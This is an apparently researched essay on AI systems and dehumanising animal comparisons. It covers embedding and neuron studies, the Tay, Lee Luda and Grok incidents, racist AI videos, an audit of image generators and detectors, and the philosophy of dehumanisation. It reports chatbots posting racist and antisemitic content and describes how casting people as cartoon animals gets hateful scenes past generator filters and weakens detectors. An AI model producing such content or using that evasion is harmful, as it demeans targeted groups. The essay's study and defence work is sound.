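Researchers have used word embeddings to measure the link between groups and animals. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) applied this method to *New York Times* articles about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. They used word2vec, a program that gives each word one embedding by learning to predict the words around it, here up to ten words away.

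To represent vermin as a single vector, Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged the embeddings of "vermin", "rodent", "rat", "mice", "cockroaches", "termite", "bedbug" and "fleas", along with the plurals of some of these words, weighting each word by its frequency. They left out "mouse" and "flea" because the newspaper used them more often in other senses, and word2vec cannot separate a word's senses.

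Suppose, in an invented example, that "rats" has the embedding (1, 0) and occurs 300 times, while "fleas" has (0, 1) and occurs 100 times. The vermin vector is then (0.75, 0.25), with a length of about 0.79. A group label at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity to it of 0.65 / 0.79, or about 0.82, and a label at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.25 / 0.79, or about 0.32. By this measure, the first group is more closely associated with vermin.

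In every year, the labels for LGBTQ people were closer to the vermin vector than "American" was. "Gay" moved away from it over the three decades, while "homosexual" showed no clear change and stayed closer to it than "gay" did. The newspaper's rules may explain part of that difference. By 2013 they limited "homosexual" to references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and to quotations and paraphrases. Some of the people the newspaper quoted were hostile.

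Almost none of these articles called anyone vermin. Among nearly 94,000 paragraphs about LGBTQ people, only three explicitly mentioned the comparison with vermin, and all three criticised it. Two words can still be close without appearing together, if both tend to occur near the same other words. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of a writer who says people "scurry" instead of "hurry".

They also checked the measure against the judgement of paid online workers, who read 120 paragraphs, half among the closest to the vermin vector and half among the furthest from it. The workers rated how strongly the author, a person quoted or a person mentioned in the paragraph regarded gay people as vermin-like. The closest paragraphs received more dehumanising ratings. The gap was widest for the people mentioned and narrowest for the author.

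Much of the association in the *New York Times* therefore seems to come from its reports of other people's prejudice. Word2vec gives each word only one embedding, so it cannot record who held the view. The check also used only paragraphs at the extremes, so it doesn't show how well the measure ranks the ordinary paragraphs in between.

### What closeness can and cannot show

Engelmann and colleagues applied the same method to ethnic and national terms in their much larger unlabelled collection of about 565,000 passages. "African", "russians", "indian", "mexican", "korean" and "chinese" were all closer to animal words than "american" was. The differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, but Engelmann and colleagues do not report how large they were, so they could be too small to affect what a model writes.

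The example given of the pattern is a sentence saying that cruelty is cruelty, whether the victim is a chicken or a malnourished member of an ethnic group. The writer mentions a people and an animal together to argue that both deserve protection, not to insult anyone. Other harmless texts can have the same effect. The animal keywords included "primates", and many primates live in Africa, so an article on wildlife would bring "African" closer to that word without mentioning any African people.

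Using "american" as the baseline also affects the result. The web passages came mainly from discussions of American and British politics, where "american" may often appear near words such as "president" and "voters", which could place it further from animal words. Engelmann and colleagues did not expect it to be a neutral label. The result might shrink, or reverse for some peoples, if the baseline were "canadian" or "german".

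Labels for groups of people are not always linked to both animals and disgust. The ethnic labels were not significantly closer than "american" to words for moral disgust, such as "sin" and "gross". Labels for gay and transgender people showed the opposite pattern. They were closer to disgust but not significantly closer to animals. A developer who looked only for animal words would therefore miss some of the hostility in the text.

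Closeness between word embeddings shows that the text contains a pattern a model could learn, but not that the text makes a comparison or that a chat model will repeat one. Word2vec has a single embedding for "Korean", whether the next word is "cooking" or "refugees", while a modern language model represents the word differently depending on the sentence. Researchers therefore have to examine chat models directly to find out how they represent peoples.

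### Neurons tied to race in three chat models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined three openly available models that had been post-trained to follow instructions: Qwen2.5-7B from China, Mistral-7B from France and Llama-3.1-8B from the United States. They gave the models texts about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people and recorded the numbers in each model's last layer. A simple classifier used these numbers to identify which group each text was about, and was right about three times in four.

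The classifier also gave the researchers a direction for each group, a list of numbers they could compare with the output of individual neurons. They searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in nearly the same direction, then listed the words each neuron makes more likely. They did the same with notes from hospital records, some of which stated a patient's race while others only mentioned a language or country that suggested it.

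Most of the words were names of groups, countries and cities, or surnames such as Huang and Wang. In all three models, neurons tied to Native Americans promoted words such as "colonial". Some neurons tied to Black people promoted "slavery" or an old racial term, and one in Qwen promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". These associations remained after post-training, but a model needs some of them, such as the link between Black Americans and segregation, to teach history well.

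The study's word lists contain almost no animal words. "Owl" and "cow" appear in the lists for white patients, but they are among fragments of computer code and are probably pieces of longer words. The closest match is a Llama neuron tied to Black patients, whose words include "tropical", "jungle", "Congo" and "Safari". These suggest the scenery of an adventure film more than a comparison with an animal. The study shows that models can store demeaning associations with peoples, but not that these associations include animals, so it is only indirect evidence about dehumanising comparisons.

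Hu and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected what the models did. They had each model guess a patient's race from notes that only hinted at it. Llama made 413 errors, and in 395 of them it called a white patient Asian. Qwen did the same in 27 of its 36 errors, while Mistral labelled a white patient Black in 16 of its 21.

The researchers reversed a neuron by multiplying its output by −5 if it was positive and by 5 if it was negative, so that it always pushed against its usual words. When they reversed neurons found through explicit mentions of race, each model stopped giving its most common wrong answer on the notes it had misread. Qwen then got all of those notes right, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. Reversing neurons found through languages and countries worked less well and left some of the bias. Stronger reversals damaged the models. With a factor of 20, Qwen gave no valid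 answer 63% of the time.

The paper's introduction states that the link between these neurons and biased behaviour persists after reversal. Its results support this for the neurons tied to languages and countries, but much less for those tied to explicit labels. The improvement is also less impressive because the models had only three answers to choose from. If a reversal stops a model from answering "Asian", only "White" and "Black" remain, and "White" was correct for most of the misread notes.

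Reversing neurons would be harder to use against animal comparisons than against guesses at a patient's race, because such a guess is a single word from a short list, whereas a model can liken people to animals with a noun, a verb such as "swarm", or a whole story. Hu and colleagues also found that models represent race through many neurons, so a developer is unlikely to be able to remove every such comparison by switching off a few.

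### From Tay to Grok

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting abuse. Fortune (2016) quotes one tweet saying that Hitler would have done a better job than "the monkey we have now". The Forward's *Microsoft’s A.I. Twitter Robot Praises Hitler, Endorses Trump, Denies Holocaust* includes the tweet and accuses the bot of racist slurs against Barack Obama, who was then president. The tweet is a clear dehumanising comparison, given the history of comparing Black people to apes.

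It is less clear who came up with the monkey comparison. Tay had a "repeat after me" option that users could exploit to make the bot post whatever they wanted, according to Ethics Unwrapped (2025), a teaching resource from the University of Texas. Someone may have dictated the monkey tweet this way, but Tay did not always copy users. After one user wrote that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, Tay soon stated it as a fact. Microsoft explained that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

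Reports on later systems describe plenty of abuse but no animal comparisons. In January 2021, the South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda. South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reports that Luda had learned its language from 10 billion private conversations on the messaging app KakaoTalk. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that Luda used a racial slur for Black people and expressed contempt for lesbian and transgender people.

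Research on language models from the same period concentrated on other stereotypes. Anas and colleagues mention a study by Abid and co-workers in which GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, linked Muslims with violence far more often than it did other religious groups, which is a stereotype but not a dehumanising comparison.

Hu and colleagues took their texts about the four groups from ToxiGen, a 2022 collection of machine-written toxic statements about minorities. Their example, in which Asians try to take over the world with karate, is again a stereotype that doesn't mention an animal. They do not say how many of the other statements mention one. Even a high number would not show how often models compare people to animals unprompted, because ToxiGen's creators deliberately generated hateful text for training and testing detectors.

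In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, called itself "MechaHitler". The Intercept (2025) reports that Grok also named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and repeatedly suggested that people with Jewish-sounding names were over-represented on the political left. These posts are antisemitic, but none compares Jews to an animal. The Intercept describes only some of Grok's posts, so others may contain animal comparisons.

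The incident is good evidence that instructions can bring out what post-training has suppressed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had just told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed three other lines after experimenting with the instructions, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. A bot with that instruction will tend to answer abuse with abuse, much as Tay did nine years earlier.

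Whichever lines were responsible, a few sentences of instructions could hardly have taught Grok about Hitler or antisemitic ideas about surnames. It must have learned these earlier, and Czopek also thinks its training probably played a part. Other models may have learned animal comparisons from their training text, and may rarely produce them for the same reason that Grok did not call itself MechaHitler under its earlier instructions.

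### Tests by nationality and language

No published study appears to report how often models from 2025 and 2026 liken particular nationalities to animals, in English or any other language. Recent tests of how models treat different peoples have measured other things. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025), for example, found that language models often completed sentences about Black, African and Haitian women with stereotypes or sexual remarks.

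The broadest multilingual test is *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), which had models write debate arguments and recorded which groups they cast in stereotyped roles. When the topic was terrorism, the models cast Arabs in the stereotyped role more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 model-language combinations. In English, GPT-4o assigned "backwardness" to Africans in 58.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 40.4%, against a baseline of 20%. The models hardly ever gave Western groups a negative role.

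Calling a people backward comes close to comparing them to animals, because it denies them refinement and recalls the colonial picture of Africans as ape-like and only partly evolved. A model that readily argues that Africans are backward has learned part of that picture. The debates did not test whether it also links Africans with apes.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) provides categories for such a test, separating comparisons to animals from those to vermin, disease, objects and monsters. A tester could use them to count comparisons to rats and apes separately from comparisons to robots, which Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy does not allow. The scheme includes definitions and examples but no rates for any model.

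A tester would also have to check that the model recognises the group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of attitudes to a Dutch street language, first checked whether models associated 80 names with the same ethnic backgrounds as Dutch participants did. One Dutch model, GEITje-7B-ultra, hardly distinguished between the names, and its few associations were the opposite of the participants'. The researchers left it out of the main experiments, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If a test used names to stand for nationalities, a model might appear unprejudiced only because it had not linked the names to those nationalities.

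Translating an English test would not be enough either. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, the language of the prompt changed which group the models treated as local and linked to certain problems. Animals' reputations also differ between cultures. The owl's differs between the West and India, so an English list of insulting animals translated into Hindi could easily omit it.

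## Comparisons made at a user's request

When a user asks an image generator to draw a group of people as animals, the comparison comes from the user, not from a misread photograph or a metaphor the model learned from old newspapers. Bigots who couldn't draw used to need a cartoonist to make such pictures. An image generator can now make them polished and realistic, and can produce more in a day than a cartoonist could.

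Advertising gives an idea of how much content users can produce with AI. Andrew (2026), in *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama*, reports for CNN that the supplements company Resilia launched more than 8,000 ads on Google in a year and a half, about fifteen a day, helped by AI that generates musical cartoons. Some contain ethnic caricatures, such as loud Greek and Italian cruise passengers who eat more than anyone else on the ship. These ads are not dehumanising comparisons, because the characters are drawn as people, but it would have taken no more work to draw them as pigs.

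### Cartoon animals that stand for people

In July 2025 the media watchdog Media Matters published *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, which describes TikTok videos in which monkeys represent Black people. One video, which had more than 600,000 views, shows monkeys running wild in a restaurant with fried chicken and watermelon, foods that racist jokes in America have long associated with Black people. Another, which had 4 million views, shows a monkey in a pink wig and long nails talking about its probation officer. Media Matters attributes the videos to Google's video generator, Veo 3, based on their labels, hashtags and eight-second length.

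Another video showed monkeys climbing about an aeroplane. Its caption named an airline but didn't mention any people, yet viewers still understood whom the monkeys were meant to represent. One comment, which received over 2,000 likes, said that even AI had "black fatigue". According to Corvi and colleagues, an output is demeaning because its audience interprets it in this way.

Cartoon animals are a hard case because the picture may contain no human face, slur or group's name. Viewers work out the target from a wig, an accent or a plate of food, any of which could appear in an innocent cartoon. One video with 5.3 million views shows a monkey running from a car that has crashed during a police chase, which might pass as slapstick on its own. Media Matters lists it among several videos that presented monkeys as the "usual suspects". A user can add words like these, and so supply the meaning,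 after generating the video.

Later in 2025, Defender Network (2025) reported on a trend of AI-generated videos called "Bigfoot Baddie", after the ape-like creature of American folklore. The videos show gorillas as sexualised caricatures of Black women, with blonde wigs, long nails and an exaggerated version of African American speech. Pages devoted to the videos gained hundreds of thousands of followers on TikTok and Instagram. One video had more than a million views on Instagram alone, according to BET's *Racist AI Trend*.

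Media Matters also found videos in which Bigfoot does not stand for Black people. In one, the creature wears a Ku Klux Klan robe and chases a Black man on horseback. In another, it works for the Border Patrol and wrestles a man to the ground. These videos are hostile to the people being chased or caught, but they don't liken those people to animals. A filter that blocked Bigfoot would remove these videos and any harmless ones about the creature, as well as the dehumanising comparisons, but it would still allow comparisons to monkeys.

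A cute style may also help disguise cruel content. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, describes TikTok cartoons in which fruit and vegetables butcher one another. It argues that the bright colours and Pixar-like animation soften the cruelty, and suggests that such videos may get past moderation because they look harmless.

### The AnimalFarm audit

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily image generators produce such pictures, using three tasks and five characters: a cat, a rabbit, a fox, a pig and Labubu, a toothy collectible doll. View counts can't show this, because nobody outside the companies knows how many requests failed.

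For the text task, the researchers collected 792 images from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, in the first half of March 2026. They kept the 35 that two annotators independently judged to show a clearly hateful scene without relying on written words, then described each scene in English and Chinese with one of five characters in place of the people. For the editing task, they took 30 hateful pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a public image library, and had models replace the people with a character while preserving the scene. The conversation task began with the same replacement, followed by a request to change the characters' poses. The scenes targeted Black, Asian, Jewish and Muslim people.

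The team ran everything three times, which made 14,250 planned requests. The models returned 13,124 images, and annotators judged 12,584 of them hateful, which is 88% of the planned requests. The table breaks this rate down by model.

| Model | Developer | Text | Editing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 99.3% | 87.6% | – |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | 98.7% | 88.0% | – |
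| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 98.7% | 87.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Alibaba | 97.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Google | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| FLUX.2 | Black Forest Labs | 94.0% | 80.0% | – |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |

(Alibaba, Tencent and Black Forest Labs have separate versions of Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage and FLUX.2 for editing.)

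GPT Image 2 had the lowest rates because it more often returned no image. When it did return one in the text task, the image was always hateful. It produced images for 54% of the text requests involving pigs and for 67% to 74% of those involving the other characters. Language made a larger difference, as the model produced images for 77% of the Chinese requests and 56% of the English ones. Its filter seems to work better in English, but Chu and colleagues warn against treating every missing image as a refusal. In the conversation task, for example, if the first request failed, the team didn't send the second but counted it as a failure too.

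The 88% is not a rate of dehumanising comparisons. The audit included no apes, Labubu is not an animal, and most people like cats and rabbits. Much of the hatefulness came from the scenes, which are racist whoever appears in them. For example, an image of a cat for sale in a slave market demeans Black people mainly because of the setting. Some of the images presumably cast people as less than human, especially those with pigs, but Chu and colleagues did not count these separately.

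The team also did not ask the models to generate the same scenes with human figures, so the audit can't show whether using animals made the models more likely to comply. It does show that most of these models drew scenes copied from racist propaganda and memes almost whenever the team asked.

All the requests come from only 65 scenes, which the annotators chose because they were blatant. For anti-Muslim imagery, there were six scenes in the text task and a single picture in the other two tasks. In the text task, 96% of the requests aimed at Muslims produced a hateful image. This is good evidence that the models have little protection against those six scenes, but it doesn't show whether Muslims are better or worse protected than other groups.

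Before labelling, the annotators saw the original version of each scene with people in it, so they knew which stereotype to expect. Someone scrolling past the same picture might miss it. The first two annotators agreed on 96% of the images, but nearly all the labels were "hateful". Going by the paper's agreement statistics, they would have agreed on about 91% by chance.

### How many of the images detectors caught

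Chu and colleagues then gave 4,370 of the hateful images to five detectors. Three were general chat models that accept pictures. The other two were LlavaGuard, a model built to judge whether images are safe, and Q16, a classifier that uses CLIP's embeddings. The table shows the share each one caught and how the detectors did on the 30 Wikimedia pictures before and after the models had replaced the people.

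| Detector | 30 originals with people | Edited versions | All 4,370 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

Every detector did worse on the edited images than on the originals. Chu and colleagues advise against comparing rates across different sets of images, but these edited images were made from the same originals, though there were only 30. In one pair, Q16 gave an anti-Asian caricature a hatefulness score of 0.73, but only 0.34 when a cat replaced the person. A map of which parts of the picture influenced the score showed that the face mattered less in the cat version. The detectors may have learned to detect racist distortions of human faces, though a few selected pairs can't establish this.

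All five detectors missed about one image in ten. Cats were the hardest character for Claude Haiku, LlavaGuard and Q16, perhaps because the models had learned to associate cats with harmless pictures. Some apparent misses may also be due to the labelling, since the annotators had seen the originals and the detectors had not.

In the team's most instructive remedy, one model describes the picture, a second step rewrites the description with people in place of the characters, and a third judges the rewritten text. This method caught 92.7% of the hateful images in a separate test and wrongly flagged 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. Without the rewriting step, it caught 69.2%. A small model the team trained for the task caught 97.2% but, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged about 50 harmless pictures. Most of the harmless pictures in the test showed everyday scenes, so the results don't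 show how either method would treat a political cartoon or an illustration for a history lesson.

### Racist content without animals

Most of the racist AI content that journalists and monitoring groups have documented shows its targets as humans rather than animals. In the most viewed video that Media Matters describes, with 14.2 million views, a white police officer shouts "Look! A Black one!" and starts shooting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) describes videos of soldiers firing at migrants in dinghies. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) reports on fake videos of Black women talking about abusing food benefits, which some viewers took as a reason to oppose the benefits altogether. More than 150 YouTube channels published AI videos that romanticised slavery in Brazil, according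 to the OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Sexualizing Slavery in Brazil Spark Outrage and Harm* (2026).

The largest count of antisemitic material comes from *AI-Generated Antisemitism* by CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online. CyberWell confirmed that 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 were antisemitic, with over 30 million views in total. A third depicted Jews as greedy, about a fifth concerned the Holocaust, and about a fifth called for violence in response to news events. CyberWell's summary gives no figure for comparisons with animals. The AnimalFarm audit tested text requests for antisemitic scenes with animal characters, and 94% produced a hateful image, but that rate covers researchers' requests, not published posts.

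Calling all this material dehumanising would make animal comparisons look far more common than the evidence shows. The material is still relevant because someone who wants to liken people to monkeys has access to the same generators, platforms and payments.

### User, developer or platform

An article in The Root on the Bigfoot videos calls AI "simply a tool" that real racists use to show their dark side anonymously. On this view, the user is to blame because they thought of the comparison, looked at the result and decided to publish it, and nobody else involved needs to have meant any harm.

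The person who makes a video may not be the one who publishes it. *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video* (Pedler, 2026) describes a campaign video in which AI-generated Black people thank Daniel Wong, a county judge, for helping them find work and pay their bills. The video contains no animals. Wong's campaign posted it and later took it down, saying that a supporter, a Black Democrat, had sent it the finished video. Even if that is true, the campaign is responsible for posting it. Blaming users also achieves little when an account is anonymous and its owner can open another.

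An image generator, unlike a pencil, can decline a request, so its developer can share the blame for a picture that a user asked for. In the AnimalFarm text task, GPT Image 2 returned no image a third of the time, while Qwen-Image returned one every time. If safeguards explain even part of that gap, developers can prevent some of these pictures, and a single change covers every user of their service. Axios reports that OpenAI stopped people from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. with its video generator, Sora, after many disrespectful videos.

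Developers can more plausibly argue that they often can't know what a picture is for. A request for a monkey running from a crashed car gives them no reason to refuse, and they never see the caption that calls the monkey a "usual suspect". They also can't monitor requests to models they have released for people to run on their own computers.

The platform has the caption, the comments and the number of views. It also chooses what to recommend, and it may profit. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 11 accounts that posted racist AI videos while selling goods through TikTok Shop, where sellers usually earn a commission of up to 20%. TikTok removed 23 videos after the Bureau contacted it. The company said it removes 99% of violating content before any user reports it, but that figure can hardly include violations it has failed to recognise.

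Platforms also differ widely in how much they remove. Of the posts in CyberWell's collection, TikTok removed 88%, Meta's platforms 67%, YouTube 28% and X 20%. Part of the difference may come from the posts themselves, since platforms remove violent ones more readily. CyberWell notes that posts glorifying violence often gathered hundreds of thousands or millions of views before they were removed.

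In the platforms' defence, they handle enormous numbers of posts, and even the best detector in the AnimalFarm audit missed a quarter of the hateful images. Greg Zakowicz, an e-commerce adviser, told the Bureau that no marketplace can catch everything. He also guessed at a motive that does little to excuse the platforms, which is that they would rather let some bad content through than wrongly block sellers and lose sales.

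Sometimes the same company makes the AI tool and owns the platform, as Google does with Veo and YouTube. *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a complaint from the game publisher Finji that TikTok ran AI-generated versions of its ads, with racist and sexist imagery, without its approval. TikTok disputes parts of this account. If Finji is right, it did not ask for the imagery, and TikTok can't blame a user for it.

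It makes more sense to judge each party by what it knew and could have stopped than to divide up a fixed amount of blame. When a caption turns an ordinary monkey video into a racist one, the user who wrote the caption is chiefly responsible. Next is a platform that keeps recommending the video after viewers have explained its meaning in the comments. When a request describes a racist scene in detail, as in the audit, the developer has enough information to refuse and shares responsibility if its model complies.

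### Satire and teaching

Strict refusals would also block legitimate work. A cartoonist may want to draw a cabinet of ministers as vultures, and a museum may need an illustration of how wartime propaganda portrayed an enemy. Some research also requires hateful pictures. Chu and colleagues needed thousands of them to test their detectors.

Anyone can claim that a comparison is satirical or educational. CyberWell found that antisemitic posts that stayed online often relied on humour or on disclaimers such as "#satire" and "for educational purposes". If a platform accepts these labels without checking the picture, any user can easily evade its rules.

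A political video from February 2026 shows how the satire defence can fail. The Truth Social account of the US president, Donald Trump, posted a video about the 2020 election that showed the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes (Fatimah and Sexton, *Trump removes racist video of Obamas after backlash*, 2026). Reuters' *Trump shares racist video depicting Obamas as apes* (2026) calls the clip "apparently AI-generated", while TheWrap's *Trump’s Truth Social Post Depicting Obamas as Apes Taken Down After Outcry* simply calls it AI-generated. KTVU's *Trump deletes racist video of Obamas as apes in Truth Social post* reports that the clip appears to come from a longer AI-generated video shared on X in October 2025.

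The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, first defended the clip as part of an internet meme that showed Trump as King of the Jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*. The White House deleted the post about 12 hours after it appeared and said a staff member had posted it by mistake. Trump said he had seen only the beginning of the video before giving it to staff to post, and declined to apologise. Tim Scott, the only Black Republican in the Senate, called it "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House".

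The longer video offers some support for Leavitt's defence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it turns several leading Democrats into animals, including a white man, Joe Biden, who appears as a primate with a banana. But the newspaper also points out that *The Lion King* contains no great apes, and the clip on Trump's account showed the Obamas without the rest of the cast. Showing Biden as a primate may insult one politician, but showing the Obamas that way repeats, even in the full version, a comparison that people have used against Black people for centuries.

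A generator could refuse to put Black politicians' faces on apes but still draw ministers as vultures, which would leave satirists nearly all of their material. Museums and teachers can usually show the historical originals, with their dates and makers, so they have little need for new images. Researchers who test detectors need new images, but they are few enough that a developer could give them separate access.

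## Why these outputs are treated as especially harmful

A developer who lets an image generator draw ministers as vultures, but not Black politicians as apes, assumes that some animal comparisons do more harm than ordinary insults. Google made a similar assumption when it gave up gorilla searches to prevent one kind of wrong label. The argument for treating such outputs as especially harmful has four premises:

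1. Likening people to animals denies that they have the same moral standing as everyone else.
2. Such comparisons have accompanied slavery, colonial rule and genocide.
3. People who see or hear the comparisons treat the targets worse.
4. A machine adds to the harm, because its outputs reach many people, look neutral or keep recurring.

One premise can be true when another is false. For example, a comparison could be a grave insult even if it led nobody to treat its targets any worse.

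### Equal moral standing

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that people really do regard others as subhuman. In *Real Dehumanization* (2025), he defines dehumanisation as conceiving of others as less than human, in the sense of having less intrinsic value. A person can therefore think a group strong or highly intelligent and still dehumanise it, as the Nazis did when they accused Jews of plotting to rule the world.

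Smith argues that dehumanisers never fully stop seeing their victims as human. People automatically recognise other human beings, but they also defer to experts, as when a physicist tells them that a solid chair is mostly empty space. If supposed experts tell them that a group only looks human, they end up believing both that its members are human and that they are not. The group then seems monstrous, much as a werewolf is more disturbing than a wolf. He thinks this state of mind helps people overcome their inhibitions against violence.

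The philosopher Kate Manne doubts that dehumanisation is usually needed to explain cruelty. In *Humanism*, Manne (2016) points out that only a human being can be a rival, a traitor or an upstart, and that people often attack others for being these things. Elliot Rodger, who carried out a massacre in Isla Vista, California, in 2014, had announced that he would punish the women of a sorority for preferring other men. He assumed that they could love and choose, and he hated them for their choices. Manne also notes that genocides often include the mass rape of women, which suggests to her that the perpetrators see their victims as human.

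The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar but milder objection. He told Illing (2018) that blaming cruelty on dehumanisation is incomplete but not entirely wrong. According to Philosophy Talk's *Toppling the Dehumanization Thesis*, he argues that people who commit violence may want to take just revenge or teach someone a lesson, and so treat their victim as a moral agent.

Manne argues that abusers who know their victims are human call them animals to put them down. Three days after the death of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, a white police officer called a group of Black protesters animals. The insult worked because the protesters could understand it and, unlike actual animals, had a human status to lose.

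Smith replies with the testimony of perpetrators and victims. In 1993 a mob in the Romanian village of Hadareni killed three Roma men and destroyed 13 Roma homes. Maria, one of the perpetrators, told a newspaper that killing "Gypsies" was not murder because they were not really people. She also called them criminals, a word that only makes sense for humans. Her words are consistent with a sceptic's view that she knew they were people and was merely abusing them, but also with Smith's view that she believed both that they were people and that they were not.

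Some of the doctors who killed disabled children under the Nazis were more explicit. Wilhelm Bayer, who ran a children's hospital in Hamburg, was charged with crimes against humanity over the murder of 56 children. He argued that such a crime could be committed only against people, and that these children were not people. As a defendant, he had an obvious reason to say this. Werner Catel, another doctor in the killing programme, is stronger evidence for Smith's view, because in the 1960s he was still advocating the killing of disabled children and describing them as beings that would never become human.

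The philosopher Stanley Cavell doubted that slave owners believed their slaves were not human. He observed that an owner who wants a Black hand to serve him at table would not be satisfied with a paw, and that he doesn't try to convert his horses to Christianity. Smith answers that people can hold contradictory beliefs, and that dehumanisers think the difference lies in a hidden essence rather than in appearance. The Nazis, for example, made Jews wear a yellow star because they could not easily tell them from anyone else.

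Smith and Manne disagree about what perpetrators believe, but the premise about moral standing doesn't depend on who is right. An animal comparison presents people as lower than others, whether it can express a belief that they are worth less, as Smith argues, or is an attempt to push them below a status the speaker knows they have, as Manne argues. Readers can recognise this in a machine's output without assuming that the machine believes anything. Manne's objection is a stronger challenge to the further idea that such comparisons are dangerous because they stop people from seeing a fellow human.

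### Over's challenges and the replies

The psychologist Harriet Over, who worked with Enock on the experiment about invented political parties, doubts that dehumanisation explains much. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, she begins by noting that people also compare themselves to animals, including ones they fear. American revolutionaries depicted themselves as a rattlesnake, while Hutu propagandists called Tutsi "snakes" as an insult. Propaganda also mixes animal words with words that apply only to people. A 1939 Nazi text called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and thieves.

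Over also criticises how psychologists measure humanness. Haslam's uniquely human traits come from comparing humans with other species. Over predicts that people asked how humans differ from angels would mention greed, jealousy and spite. Propagandists accuse their victims of these faults, which makes the victims seem more human when the comparison is with angels.

Seeming less than human does not always put someone in danger. Babies lack reason and refinement, but their parents adore them. People in Britain donate far more to the RSPCA, the main animal welfare charity, than to Shelter, the best-known charity for the homeless. People have also often attacked others for supposed faults that only humans can have, as when lynch mobs in the United States claimed to be punishing the guilty.

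Over instead proposes that animal words are unusually efficient insults. Calling a group "enemies" presents it as a threat, while calling it "lice" also presents it as dirty, low in status and all alike. Calling a group "pandas" would be odd but not very offensive, even though pandas are no more human than rats.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse Over of attacking a straw man. They argue that dehumanisation is a matter of degree, in which people see a group as less human than others but not literally as another species. It is therefore no surprise to them that a propagandist also calls the group's members thieves. They add that animal words convey both dislike and the idea that some people are lesser humans who do not deserve humane treatment.

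Other critics accept part of Over's case. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, suggest that people judge how human someone is by their resemblance to a typical human, much as they see a penguin as a less typical bird than a robin. A criminal would then count as human, but an atypical one. They concede that many theories assume, without testing it, that people will care about anyone they recognise as having a human-like mind.

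In a later response, *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over asks what evidence could count against her critics' view. If people dehumanise some groups but not others, and sometimes their own group or even themselves, almost any result fits. Research on infrahumanisation treats guilt as a negative emotion because it feels bad, but people think well of someone who feels guilty. Over proposes a sharper test using hostility, which is also uniquely human but reflects badly on a person. If people ascribe more hostility to outsiders than to their own group, she argues, favouritism explains the results better than dehumanisation does. The 2001 finding that people ascribed more resentment to their own group may already count against that explanation.

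On Over's account, animal comparisons are still harmful, but they differ less from other negative labels. If calling people "lice" harms them by making them seem dirty and dangerous, calling them "criminals" may harm them just as much. A tester who counted only ape labels would then miss much of the harm, including that from the crime-related labels CLIP gave to Black faces. Vaes and colleagues would answer that Black people experience the comparison with apes as dehumanising, not merely as negative. Alciné's reaction to the Google tag supports their view.

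### Slavery, lynching and genocide

Animal comparisons have accompanied atrocities. Besides Nazi and Hutu propaganda, Smith cites Morgan Godwyn, who reported in 1680 that English supporters of slavery had told him Africans resembled men but were not men. In 1868 the Black minister Henry McNeal Turner told the Georgia legislature that a gentleman had likened Black people to orangutans and chimpanzees. According to the historian Mia Bay, formerly enslaved people often praised a good owner simply for recognising that they were humans and not animals.

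It is much harder to show that the comparisons helped to cause the violence. They may have made killing easier, but hatred or a political plan could have produced both the comparisons and the killing. Perpetrators may also adopt the comparisons afterwards as an excuse. Elie Ngarambe, who took part in the Rwandan genocide, said later that he and others had not known that Tutsi were human beings. His statement could be an honest memory or a way of coping with what he did.

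Scholars may also have found so many animal words because they were looking for them. Over recommends coding Nazi propaganda and Rwandan radio broadcasts with a method fixed in advance, so that researchers count "traitor" and "enemy" as carefully as "rat". If animal words turned out to be one kind of slur among many, it would be harder to argue that they played a special role in the violence.

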